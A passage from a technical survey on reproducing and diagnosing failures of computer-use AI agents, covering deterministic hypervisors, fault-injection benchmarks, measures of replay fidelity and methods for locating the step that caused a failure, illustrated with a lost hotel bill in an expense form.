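- *A computed clock.* When a program asks for the time, the hypervisor returns a value that depends only on what the machine has executed so far. A slow host therefore doesn't change what the program sees.
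- *A single channel for outside input.* The hypervisor uses a special processor instruction to pass commands and random seeds into the machine and to take logs out. The simulated network and disks are inside the machine, so their behaviour is deterministic too.
- *Branching runs.* Every point where the machine receives input is a place where a later run can receive something different. The runs form a tree whose branches share a past.

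The clock was hard to build because the obvious measure of progress is the number of completed instructions, and Antithesis found that Intel's counters get about one instruction in a trillion wrong. At three billion instructions per second, that is an error every five or six minutes. Small errors matter because they spread. In the Signals and Threads podcast episode *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), Wilson says that changing one bit in a Linux machine's memory makes its whole state different within tens of microseconds. Antithesis says it worked around the miscounting, but hasn't published how.

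The processor also responds late when the counter reaches a target. Brink (2026), a Bitcoin research centre, measured this delay while building a deterministic hypervisor called Bedrock. In about 34,000 trials, the machine ran up to 301 instructions past the target. Bedrock can stop the count early and execute the remaining instructions one at a time. A newer processor feature reduced the overshoot to zero in most cases and to one instruction in about 9%.

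Brink also tried a simpler design that delivered timer signals only when the machine paused for some other reason. Signals arrived up to about 0.2 seconds late in virtual time. In the expense form, a delay that long could make a dialog open at 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4. The delay would be the same every time, so the run would still repeat, but it would test different timing from what the developer intended.

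The tree of runs suits the expense claim. The browser, form, server and database can run in one virtual machine. The hypervisor executes steps 1 to 6 once, then starts a branch for each dialog delay. The branches share unchanged memory, as DeltaBox's process copies do.

Customers report good results from running unmodified software in Antithesis. The trading firm Jane Street says its first run found two unknown bugs in a messaging system that it already tested heavily. emptysqua.re's *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference*, written by an engineer at the database company MongoDB, describes a bug that had appeared once in years of stress testing. Antithesis found that bug and several other rare ones reliably in about 24 hours. Jane Street is an investor in Antithesis, and neither account compares Antithesis with another method given the same computing time.

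This answers most of the objection about commercial software, since the hypervisor only needs the program to run on an x86 processor. It doesn't help with software on someone else's servers, and Antithesis says customers still have to replace outside services with imitations. If the company rented its expense system from a vendor, the developer would have to write a stand-in. Antithesis also grew out of testing databases and servers, and the FreeBSD Foundation's account of Antithesis lists user-interface testing among its future plans, so using it for a desktop full of office programs would be less proven.

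### Keeping the model outside the box

The model usually runs on a provider's servers, and even a team with its own model would find it far too slow on one processor core. The model's replies and the time each one takes therefore have to enter the simulation as inputs. The hypervisor can stop the virtual clock while the real model generates a reply, then advance it by either the recorded delay or one drawn from the seed.

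With a live model, the seed alone no longer determines the run. A seed that passes once may fail the next time because the model clicks somewhere else, so the developer has to save the model's replies along with the seed to replay a run. If the team hosts the model itself, deterministic inference would remove that variation.

The ten-seed experiment doesn't need a live model. The dialog always appears after the step 7 screenshot, so the model would receive the same image in every run, and its recorded reply is valid for all ten seeds. The simulator can deliver the click, check whether the form saved the bill, and stop. If it went further, the screens would differ. With a delay of 2.58 seconds, for example, the next screenshot would probably show the dialog, and the recorded reply for step 8 would make no sense.

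Full runs need new replies from the model, and a simulated clock doesn't make those faster or cheaper. Aggarwal and colleagues measured a cost of $7.39 per long task for GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate 10,000 seeds would cost about $74,000. A sensible compromise is to use recorded replies to search thousands of timings around one step, then run the complete agent on a few dozen of the most informative seeds.

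### Faults that nobody included

If the expense-form simulator varies only the dialog's delay, running more seeds won't reveal what happens when a banner pushes "Save item" down the page. FoundationDB's developers had this problem when they assumed stronger guarantees than operating systems gave, which caused several bugs. A hypervisor reduces the problem by running the real browser and server, including behaviour that nobody thought to model, but it can't produce a vendor's new pop-up. Recordings of real failures are therefore a good source of faults to add to the simulator, as production bugs were for FoundationDB.

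A saved seed can also stop reproducing a failure. If a new version of the simulator draws one extra random number at login, every later draw changes, and the dialog may no longer open at 0.40 seconds under seed 2. The developer should save the drawn values as well as the seed, and turn an important failure into an ordinary test with the delay hard-coded. Computing each draw from the seed, the event name and the step number also prevents an extra draw elsewhere from changing it.

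*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a scheme like this to test agents that call software tools. It derives each possible fault, such as a timeout or a malformed reply, from the task, step, trial seed and several other values, including the name of the method being tested. Two methods could therefore get different faults at the same step, even though the aim is to compare them under matching faults.

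*ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests how well a conversation survives a switch between model providers, uses a simpler method. It uses the seed 42 once to generate a list that gives each of 150 conversations a turn at which the provider fails. Both systems in the comparison read that list, so they meet the same failure at the same turn, and later changes to the generator can't alter the list.

### Agent benchmarks that inject faults

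Fault injection, or causing failures on purpose, is common in testing distributed systems, and several recent benchmarks apply it to agents that use graphical interfaces. Most of these benchmarks specify the disturbance in a configuration file or build it into the page, and don't search over seeds.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy between the agent and the website to add faults without changing either. The proxy can delay a response, return a server error or insert a pop-up. A rule that applies to a fixed request, such as the third one for a page, is easy to repeat. If the rule picks a request at random, the developer has to save the seed or the resulting choice to repeat it. For the expense form, a proxy like this could delay the server's session message and so change when the dialog appears.

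*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to OSWorld, including pop-ups, lost network connections and accidental clicks. A researcher can set the content of a pop-up or the step at which an accidental click happens. Pop-ups cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use, from 24.2% to 10.3%. The models sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when it didn't cover the button they needed. All the models compared are much weaker than current ones, which may not show a drop of the same size.

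In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that behave the same way every time and tested agents on them with and without disturbances. On average, agents passed about 54% of checkpoints on the undisturbed sites, 46% when each action had a 35% chance of failing, and 43% when pop-ups appeared. People passed every checkpoint in all conditions, but needed about three more steps when actions failed or pop-ups appeared.

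*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) built 42 kinds of disturbance into saved web pages and Android apps, and ran each task three times with the disturbance and three times without it. Timing disturbances reduced the success rate most, by 35.3% relative to undisturbed runs, compared with 16.0% for purely visual ones. However, the success rate is pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeds, so it would nearly always miss an occasional failure like the late dialog.

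Specifying only the step at which a disturbance occurs is also too coarse for this kind of failure. Dialogs at 0.4 and 2.5 seconds both appear during step 7, but only the first causes the hotel bill to be lost. To detect this difference, a benchmark would have to sample the delay after the screenshot in milliseconds, control when the click arrives, and save both times with the result.

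## Measuring whether a replay is faithful

If the hotel bill goes missing again when a developer replays the bad expense run, the replay still may not have reproduced the original failure. To check, the developer has to compare the two runs in more detail, and the result depends on what they compare.

### Four things to compare

| Comparison | In the expense claim | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
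| Displayed or printed output | The screenshot after each step | Anything off the screen, such as the time left on the session timer |
| Stored data | The items in the expense database | State held only in memory, such as the hotel bill typed into the side panel |
| Verdict | The grader's finding that the hotel bill is missing | Any difference between one way of losing the bill and another |
| A further action | The result of clicking "Save item" | Anything that this action doesn't use |

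Comparing verdicts is an especially weak test for failed runs. A task can usually fail in many more ways than it can succeed, so a replay that breaks completely will still match the original verdict. In its audit, *Repair or Resample?* instead compared the reused part of each run with the recording, and all 1,608 replay attempts matched. This rules out errors in the recorded history, but not differences outside the recording.

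Comparing further actions comes closest to what a developer needs. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, a study of how agents undo their mistakes, define a successful restoration this way. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the result of carrying out the actions *a* from state *s*, a restored state *ŝ* is as good as the original when

*T*(*ŝ*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*)

The reason for this definition is that a hidden settings file can change while the screenshot stays the same. But a developer can try only a few of the possible actions, so a match is evidence only about the state those actions depend on.

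### The same replays, counted four ways

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as Spotify and Gmail. They took all 71 failures from an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o agent and reran the recorded code in fresh copies of the apps. They didn't call the model, so the agent's choices couldn't vary.

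They replayed each failure twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 284 replays. In the first condition, they restored the run's declared settings, including the random seed, 123. In the second, they also reset the random generator to 123 before every interaction, meaning each piece of code the agent had run.

The strictest check required a match in all the printed output, 12 files listing the changes to the apps' databases, and the grader's verdict with its counts of passed and failed tests. The table shows how many of the 71 cases matched in both replays.

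| What had to match | Settings restored | Generator also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| The same, ignoring differences in how error messages are displayed | 42 | 70 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Resetting the generator seems to fix 26 mismatches under the strictest check, but only four when the check compares just the database and verdict. One case never finished, even with a ten-minute limit, so its end state is unknown. Liu and Lu report it separately instead of counting it as a mismatch.

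Most of the gap came from login tokens, the strings that prove an agent has logged in. AppWorld picks each token's expiry time at random, so a replay can print a different token without changing any of the user's data. In 25 cases, the replay with restored settings stopped at such a difference. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code anyway, 24 of the 25 cases produced the same database changes and verdict as the original run, and the other was the case that never finished.

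The number of login requests also mattered. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed the strictest check under both conditions. Of the 30 runs with more than one, one passed with the settings restored and 27 with the generator reset.

Ignoring the tokens is reasonable when the replay executes fixed code, but a live model might respond differently to the changed text. In the four remaining cases, the phone app's database also contained different user records and messages, including password-reset codes. A check of only the printed output and verdicts would have accepted all four, because both matched.

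### When matching end states diverge

Even the strictest check can miss a difference between replays. In one case, with 65 interactions and 1,365 requests to the apps, both kinds of replay passed the check, and the contents of every database table matched. Liu and Lu then ran one more line of code in each replay to request a password-reset code for the same email address. Both replays reported success and printed the same response, but their databases now differed.

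The random generators had been at different positions, so the apps had drawn different codes. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same new seed just before the request, the databases matched. Either code would work for someone who read it from the email. But if a computer-use agent had typed the original code in the next step, replaying those keystrokes would fail.

Besides the generator's position, the replays had a hidden difference in their login tokens. The 20 logins in this case had produced 20 different tokens with the settings restored, but the same token every time with the generator reset. In both replays, Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the latest token, then tried to create a playlist with the first. In the replay with different tokens, the first was still valid and the program created the playlist. In the replay with a single token, logging out had cancelled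 it, so the app rejected the request. Both runs used the same seed from the start of the program, so aligning the generators wasn't enough to make the results match. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, outside the database files that the check compared.

These results come from one old version of AppWorld and one agent. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 cases from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and found no differences. They chose those cases to cover different tools, so neither result gives a general rate of replay errors.

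### Identical copies that were all wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem with snapshots using AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools can fail at random at a chosen rate. They saved snapshots of 24 mid-run states, let the original runs continue, and compared them with runs restored from the snapshots. A fixed program chose every action and retried failed calls, so again no model was involved.

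The restored copies ran in new processes that started with the same seed as the original. The table shows how many of the 24 states gave different results.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original against a fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original against prefix re-execution | 0 | 0 |
| Original against a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 | 0 |
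| Original against a snapshot that includes the generator's position | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade, in any of these runs | 0 | 0 |

Five copies can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the seed produces the numbers 0.61, 0.03, 0.88, 0.47 and 0.12, and a tool call fails when its number is below 0.05. The original run has used three numbers by the time of the snapshot, so its next two calls get 0.47 and 0.12 and succeed. The snapshot doesn't include the generator's position, so every copy starts again at 0.61, and the second call in all five gets 0.03 and fails.

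The original and restored runs differed in 38% and 83% of states, compared with about 45% and 84% expected from completely unrelated random numbers. Using the same seed had therefore barely helped, and had mainly made the fault harder to detect. In a separate test without a common seed, the five copies disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so it was at least possible to tell that something was wrong.

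The problem never showed up in the final grade because the program retried each tool until it worked. An agent that gave up after one error might have received a different grade, but the experiment didn't test this.

A full virtual machine snapshot would save the position of any generator inside the machine, but it would not save the position of the harness's own generator if the harness runs outside the machine.

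### Measuring a replay agreement rate

A replay agreement rate is the share of replays that match a reference run on a specified comparison. The reference must be a separate execution, either the original run or one rebuilt by prefix re-execution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have measured perfect agreement if they had compared restored copies only with one another.

The developer should also run the reference twice and compare the results. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp left their runs unseeded at the 5% failure rate, the original continuation differed from a restored one in 11 of 24 states, and two live continuations differed from each other in 13. Without the live comparison, someone might have blamed the snapshot for all 11 differences.

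It's important to choose the comparison before looking at the results. Liu and Lu's replays with restored settings agreed 59% of the time under the strictest check and 99% of the time on the verdict alone, so anyone who chooses afterwards can make the same tool look poor or nearly perfect. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a replay comparison that uses 26 rules to ignore values such as timestamps and temporary file paths. The researchers sensibly fixed these rules on scripted dry runs before the first agent run.

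The plan should also specify when to collect the data. AppWorld's grader can switch the program to another copy of the database, so saving the database changes after grading can save the wrong ones. Saving after grading would have cut Liu and Lu's matches from 42 to 35 with the settings restored, and from 68 to 58 with the generator reset. In all ten affected cases with the generator reset, saving from the original database fixed the mismatch. It is simpler to save the data before the grader runs.

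#### What 24 out of 24 means

Suppose all 24 replays match. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 0.025^(1/*n*) to 1 when all *n* replays match. The lower end is the true rate at which *n* matches in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. For 24 replays,

0.025^(1/24) = 0.858

so the result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 86% to 100%. A tool that gets one replay in ten wrong could easily produce it. Showing that the rate is at least 95% would take 72 matches without a failure, and 99% would take 368.

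The interval assumes that the replays are independent and randomly sampled from the cases of interest. Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose their 24 states to cover combinations of subject, difficulty and position in the run, so they caution against applying the interval to other states. Replaying the bad expense-claim run 24 times measures how reliably that recording replays. To measure how well the tool replays expense claims in general, the developer needs recordings of many different runs.

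#### Testing the detector

A perfect agreement rate can also mean that the comparison doesn't work. To check, the developer can plant a known difference and see whether the comparison detects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed single fields in their snapshots, such as a counter or the contents of a grid cell, and their check detected all 45 changes. But this tested only fields in the snapshot, so it couldn't have revealed that the generator position was missing.

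To test for missing state, the developer has to leave something out deliberately. Liu and Lu did this with a simulated file system from the Berkeley benchmark, making one complete copy and one with no record of the current folder. Both passed a check of the visible state. The omission became visible only when each copy then created a file. The complete copy put it in the right folder, and the other put it in the top-level folder.

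A developer can also plant a difference to test whether a restore takes effect, by changing a record, restoring the snapshot and checking that the change is gone. This test can catch a fault that Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in AppWorld. When they restored its database files, the program reported no error but kept using the database in its memory. They discovered this only by comparing the data.

The opposite test uses cases that should match. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) required its replay method to reproduce a benchmark's own scores on complete runs before using it on shortened ones. The method failed this test on the airline tasks, so the paper doesn't report results for them.

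### What a replay on a real screen has to match

The experiments by Liu and Lu and by Pakhomov and Nijkamp compare text and data because they use programs that call tools. A comparison for the expense form also needs the screenshots, the element under each click, and when the dialog appears. Requiring identical pixels would reject a replay because of a blinking cursor, but a looser rule can miss real errors.

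*TreeCUA* (2026), a system for exploring desktop tasks, accepts a replayed state if the root-mean-square difference between the two screenshots is below 5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. If a fraction *f* of the pixel values change by *d* and the rest stay the same, the difference is *d*√*f*. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, the rule would treat these changes as follows:

| Change | Pixels changed | Size of change | Difference | Result |
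|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking text cursor | 40 | 255 | 1.1 | Accepted |
| One wrong digit in the hotel bill | 80 | 200 | 1.2 | Accepted |
| The session dialog | 80,000 | 100 | 19.6 | Rejected |

The pixel counts are invented, but a wrong digit and a harmless cursor difference will change a similar number of pixels on any large screen, so lowering the limit can't reliably separate them. The comparison has to mask the cursor and read the amount separately, from the page or the database.

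Another common measure, structural similarity, compares patterns of brightness and contrast. *ViBR* (2026), which replays app bugs from video reports, tested using this measure to tell whether two screens showed the same state. The measure scored only 0.60 to 0.64 out of 1, partly because layouts shift between devices.

Rules for comparing actions can also be too loose. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats two clicks as equal if their positions differ by at most 5% of the screen's width and height, and it ignores differences in typed text. This works for the paper's purpose of finding the steps where a model in training is unsure what to do. In a replay of the expense claim, the same rules would accept a click 50 pixels below "Save item" and a wrong amount typed for the hotel bill.

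### The closest measurements so far

Bang and colleagues measured something close to an agreement rate for desktop replay. They collected successful runs by five models on OSWorld and a similar Windows benchmark, repeated the recorded actions three times, and kept the runs that passed the grader every time. The share they kept averaged 64.4% and ranged from 18% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Windows benchmark.

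The success rate for a single replay should be between 64% and 86%. It would be 64% if some runs always replayed successfully and the rest always failed, and 86% if every run had the same chance of success, since 0.86³ is about 0.64. This rate reflects only whether the verdicts matched, but the runs were successes, which are harder to match by accident than failures.

For their main experiment, Bang and colleagues required an image structural similarity of at least 0.99 and success after the remaining recorded actions. Human judges preferred this combined test to one without the image comparison 82% of the time, and to one without the remaining actions 63% of the time. The judges had to decide whether two states matched, so they may have given less weight to differences they couldn't see.

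In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested replay on failed runs, though on phones rather than computers. They repeated the recorded actions from 80 runs up to the agent's first mistake. The phone reached the same faulty state in 65 of them (81%, 95% Wilson interval 71% to 88%). A main cause of the 15 mismatches was state left over from earlier tasks. For example, recently used apps had changed places in a list, so the same actions could lead somewhere else. The researchers rebuilt the faulty states for those 15 runs by hand and saved them as snapshots.

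Other projects check their replays, but their checks don't show how often replay is faithful. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators confirmed that the recorded actions behind each desktop test case replayed correctly, so the finished benchmark contains only replays that worked. Chai and colleagues compare screenshots and task results before and after restoring a browser, but warn that a match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour afterwards.

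None of these studies compares restored desktops with a separately executed reference and then tests for hidden state with a further action. For the expense form, a developer could restore the step 7 snapshot, send the recorded click at 2,100 ms and open the list of saved items. They would then re-execute the prefix with the recorded delays, repeat the same actions, and compare the dialog's timing, the element under the click and the saved items. To test the comparison itself, they could delay the session timer by two seconds in one copy, so that the dialog appears after the click and the hotel bill is saved. If the comparison still showed a match, it would be missing the difference that caused the failure.

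## Finding the step that caused the failure

A faithful replay lets a developer reproduce the loss of the hotel bill as often as they like, but they still have to find the step that caused it. They can read the trajectory, or have a model read it, and pick the step that looks wrong. Or they can restore the run at a suspect step, change one thing, and check whether the outcome changes when the agent continues. Reading takes much less work, but it produces an untested guess.

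### Reading the trajectory

Annotators labeled the 184 failed OSWorld runs in *CUADebug* by working backwards from the final symptom to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. They attributed 110 failures to reasoning and control, 36 to misreading the screen, 25 to acting on the wrong target or in the wrong way, and 13 to the environment or tools.

The researchers then tested whether a model could identify the same step and choose the same error type from a list of 29. In one method, the model answered after a single pass over the trajectory. In the other, it inspected steps one at a time, with screenshots from before and after each action. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers matched the annotators' on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

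| What had to match | Single pass | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| Error type | 30.1% | 37.1% |
| Step, within two | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Exact step | 21.0% | 29.4% |
| Error type and exact step | 11.2% | 19.6% |

Inspecting steps also helped two other debugging models on these runs. Results were mixed on runs by other agents (about 30 from each), and the single pass sometimes did better.

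Failures like the late dialog were the hardest to recognise. The debugger's F1 score was 0.85 for reasoning and control failures but 0.35 for environment and tool failures, of which there were only 13. F1 combines the share of the debugger's labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. In the expense claim, the ordinary screenshots before and after step 7 look like a successful save, so a reader would probably blame step 12, where the agent submits the claim without checking the list of saved items.

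Newer models still struggle to locate the source of an error. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 failures, including 107 OSWorld runs with a median length of 167 steps. The best score on this task was 41.1 out of 100, by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even with partial credit for near misses. The models also had to explain how the error led to the final failure. In one setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.9 for whether the trajectory supported its explanations, but only 15.0 for finding the same events as the annotators and 2.9 for connecting them in the same way. A well-supported explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the right chain of events.

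Even an imperfect diagnosis can help the agent. In *CUADebug*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retried failed tasks from one step before the mistake. It completed 13.9% of tasks when it had only the history of the failed run, 28.5% with a model's diagnosis, and 29.9% when it also had notes from earlier failures. With the human annotators' diagnosis, it completed only 20.1%, although it avoided the original mistake at least as often as with the others. *CUADebug* notes that the conditions also differed in how the prompt presented the diagnosis and, in one case, in the restart step. The results therefore suggest that a diagnosis helps, but they can't show whose diagnosis was best.

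### What the benchmarks measure

Who&When, released in 2025, is a widely used benchmark for finding the faulty step. It has 184 failed tasks from multi-agent systems. People labelled the decisive error in each, the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed. The best early methods found the exact step about 14% of the time.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for 126 of these tasks. GPT-5.5 found the labelled step in 45.2% of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45.2% to 50.0% over repeated runs, and no model in the comparison did better. Picking a step at random would find it in 11.9%.

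Errors in the labels may explain some of those misses. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, it found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the certain labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) creates failures with a known cause, so it doesn't rely on a reader's judgement to identify the faulty step. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there, and lets the run continue. The pipeline keeps only the injections that turn success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), a paper that trains on the benchmark. This produced 12,326 failed runs.

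Harmless edits can still pass such a filter by chance. The expense task fails 30% of the time even without an edit, so a harmless edit tested with only one continuation would pass 30% of the time. Injected errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

A benchmark can also contain cues that reveal its answers. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), small models trained on the labels of the ALFAgent benchmark scored 99.7% to 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. They had learned to look for where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more task-related reasoning after that point, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

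### Changing one thing and continuing

*Causal Agent Replay* looks for the cause by experiment. It keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, changes one thing at that point, and lets the agent make all later decisions afresh. Because the agent's replies vary, it repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the original outcome. It offers five operations:

| Operation | Example at step 7 of the expense claim |
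|---|---|
| Redraw the decision | The same model replies again to the same screenshot |
| Force an action | The harness takes a second screenshot instead of clicking |
| Replace an observation | The model receives a screenshot that already shows the dialog |
| Edit the context | The history includes a warning that the session may expire |
| Change the model | A different model takes over from step 7 |

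Redrawing a reply is the most basic test because it changes only the random sampling. If new replies at a step often lead to success, the failure was not yet inevitable when the agent reached that step.

However, redrawing an early step also redraws the later ones. If the agent does something different at step 5, the screen at step 6 may be different, and the recorded reply to the old screen no longer fits. The model has to reply again at step 6, then at step 7, and so on. In symbols, let *F*ₖ be the probability of failure after redrawing step *k*, and π(*a*) the probability that the model chooses action *a* there. Then

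*F*ₖ = Σₐ π(*a*) × *P*(failure | the agent does *a* at step *k*, then continues live)

The last term includes every later decision. Even if step 5 had no influence, redrawing it would still make some failed runs succeed, because step 6 would be redrawn too. Step 5's effect could then look as large as step 6's.

*Causal Agent Replay* therefore ignores the size of the effect and picks the last step where redrawing the decision still makes a difference, meaning that the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. The paper calls this step the point of commitment. After it, new decisions no longer prevent the failure.

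### Eighty continuations of the expense claim

Suppose the developer has a private copy of the expense form and snapshots from the start of steps 5, 6 and 7. The snapshots include the session timer, and the machine keeps running while the model generates its response. The developer redraws each of the three steps 20 times. In a fourth set of 20 continuations, the developer redraws step 7 again, but the test server delays the dialog until half a second after the click.

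| Change | Failures out of 20 | 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from step 5 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| Redraw from step 6 | 9 | 26% to 66% |
| Redraw from step 7 | 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Redraw from step 7, dialog held back | 0 | 0% to 16% |

The original run failed, so the effect of redrawing is the share of continuations that succeed. That share is 55% at step 6 (interval 34% to 74%) and zero at step 7, so the rule selects step 6.

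But the agent did nothing wrong at step 6: it typed the right amount into the right field. Redrawing the step helps because a new reply takes a different amount of time, which changes when the agent reaches step 7. The agent still loses the bill unless step 6 takes at least 0.4 seconds longer than before or is more than 1.7 seconds shorter. If it takes that much longer, the dialog is already open in the next screenshot and the agent dismisses it. If it is that much shorter, the click saves the bill before the dialog opens, provided the click still comes 2.1 seconds after the screenshot.

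Sampling a new reply at step 7 is too late to prevent the failure. The agent already has a screenshot without the dialog, and the dialog opens 0.4 seconds later, before the model can finish any reply.

The fourth set of continuations shows that the failure comes from a race between the dialog and the click. The agent starts from the same state and sees the same screenshot as in the third set, but the dialog now appears after the click, and the bill is safe every time. If the dialog's timing made no difference, the chance that all 20 failures in the 40 runs would fall in the third set is about 1 in 138 billion.

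Both answers are correct. Step 6 is the last decision where a different choice could have avoided the failure, and the race explains why a correct click lost the hotel bill. A developer who treated step 6 as the mistake might try to change how the agent types, which would only shift the timing. If they knew about the race, they could instead add a check just before the click or change the dialog.

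To test whether step 6 matters only through its timing, the developer could resample the reply at that step again, but advance the machine's clock by the recorded amount each time. If nearly all of those continuations failed, the content of the reply would be irrelevant to the failure.

The five operations in *Causal Agent Replay* change what the model receives, what it does, or which model is used. None of them changes when the dialog opens, and even replacing the screenshot leaves the page unchanged. For computer-use agents, the developer also needs to be able to change the environment. Otherwise, a search over the agent's steps will always end at one of those steps, even if the environment caused the failure.

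The experiment's 80 continuations need about 540 model replies if each ends at step 12, compared with 960 for 80 runs from the beginning. Twenty continuations per set are enough to detect differences this large, but too few to show whether step 5 or step 6 matters more, since those results differ by a single run. Reliably distinguishing a 40% failure rate from a 45% one would take about 1,500 continuations per set.

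### When two steps are jointly responsible

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the agent types the wrong amount at step 6, then skips a review page at step 11 that would have revealed the error, and that each step, when resampled, goes wrong 30% of the time, independently of the other.

If both steps stay as recorded, the claim always fails. If the developer redraws either step and keeps the other, the failure rate drops to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points. Those add up to 140 points, which is more than the original failure rate of 100%.

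Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the responsibility without counting any of it twice. Let *v*(*S*) be the failure rate when the steps in the set *S* keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. The Shapley value of a step is the average amount by which the failure rate rises when the developer adds that step to *S*, taken over every order in which the steps could join. Here *v* is 0.09 with neither step fixed (0.3 × 0.3), 0.3 with one, and 1 with both. A step raises the rate by 0.21 if it joins first and by 0.7 if it joins second, so its value is

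½ × (0.21 + 0.7) = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, which is exactly the difference between 1 and 0.09.

*Causal Agent Replay* tested its estimator on an artificial model with the same total of 0.91. The estimator assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to an irrelevant third step. In another artificial model with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule found the decisive middle step. The paper validated the two methods only on these artificial models, so it hasn't shown that either finds the right cause in a real agent's failure.

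Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Twelve steps can form 4,096 different sets, so running 20 continuations of each would take 81,920 runs. The tool reduces this number by sampling random orders of the steps. On a graphical interface, keeping a later step fixed while resampling an earlier one can also send a recorded click to a screen where it makes no sense.

### Testing a written diagnosis

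DoVer, a debugger built by Ma and colleagues, combines reading and intervention by having a model propose a cause and then testing it. It first splits a failed run into attempts, each with a plan and the steps that carried it out. For each attempt, it suggests a faulty step, rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and continues the run from a saved checkpoint. It tests each proposed fix three times.

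A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two continuations but make little or no progress. The table shows the results for agents running on GPT-4o and lists partly validated diagnoses in a separate column.

| Tasks | Attempts tested | Successful continuations | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
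|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

On a set of maths problems, 49.0% of continuations succeeded. Two simpler methods, which asked the system to criticise and revise its final answer, rescued none of the 26 failed runs in the dataset in the second row.

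More than half of the diagnoses in the table were inconclusive, mostly because the agents couldn't or didn't follow the new instruction. In one case, the debugger told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added a scrolling command and improved the handling of PDF files, the debugger could fix three of the inconclusive cases.

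If an agent is given a diagnosis and fails again, that doesn't prove the diagnosis is wrong. In the *Fine-MFA* experiments, agents were restarted just before the mistake and given the annotators' diagnosis, but they completed only 31% to 32% of the tasks. One agent was told it had chosen a plate instead of a plum, then moved the plate again.

A continuation can also succeed when the hint didn't help. In the expense claim, 11 of the 20 continuations from step 6 succeeded without any advice. If a debugger added a useless hint at step 6 and the success rate stayed at 55%, there would be a 57% chance that at least two of three continuations succeeded, and the hint's diagnosis would then count as validated under the rule. To avoid this, the developer needs to compare these continuations with others from the same step that don't include the hint.

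*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the test result to revise the diagnosis. It proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a matching correction, and shows the model how the outcome changed before the model gives its final answer. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than every other method using the same model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

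The experiments also included corrections with no useful content and corrections at the wrong step, which are good controls for the possibility that any extra message would help. However, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the main replays ran at temperature zero and the controls at 0.2, so they also differed in how much the model's replies could vary.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on new tasks instead of the original run. It builds tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. If there are at least three such tasks and the same mistake recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the system attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. For the expense claim, this could mean trying other forms with session warnings. That would show whether the agent often loses data this way, but not what happened at step 7 of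 the bad run.

### The case for testing causal claims

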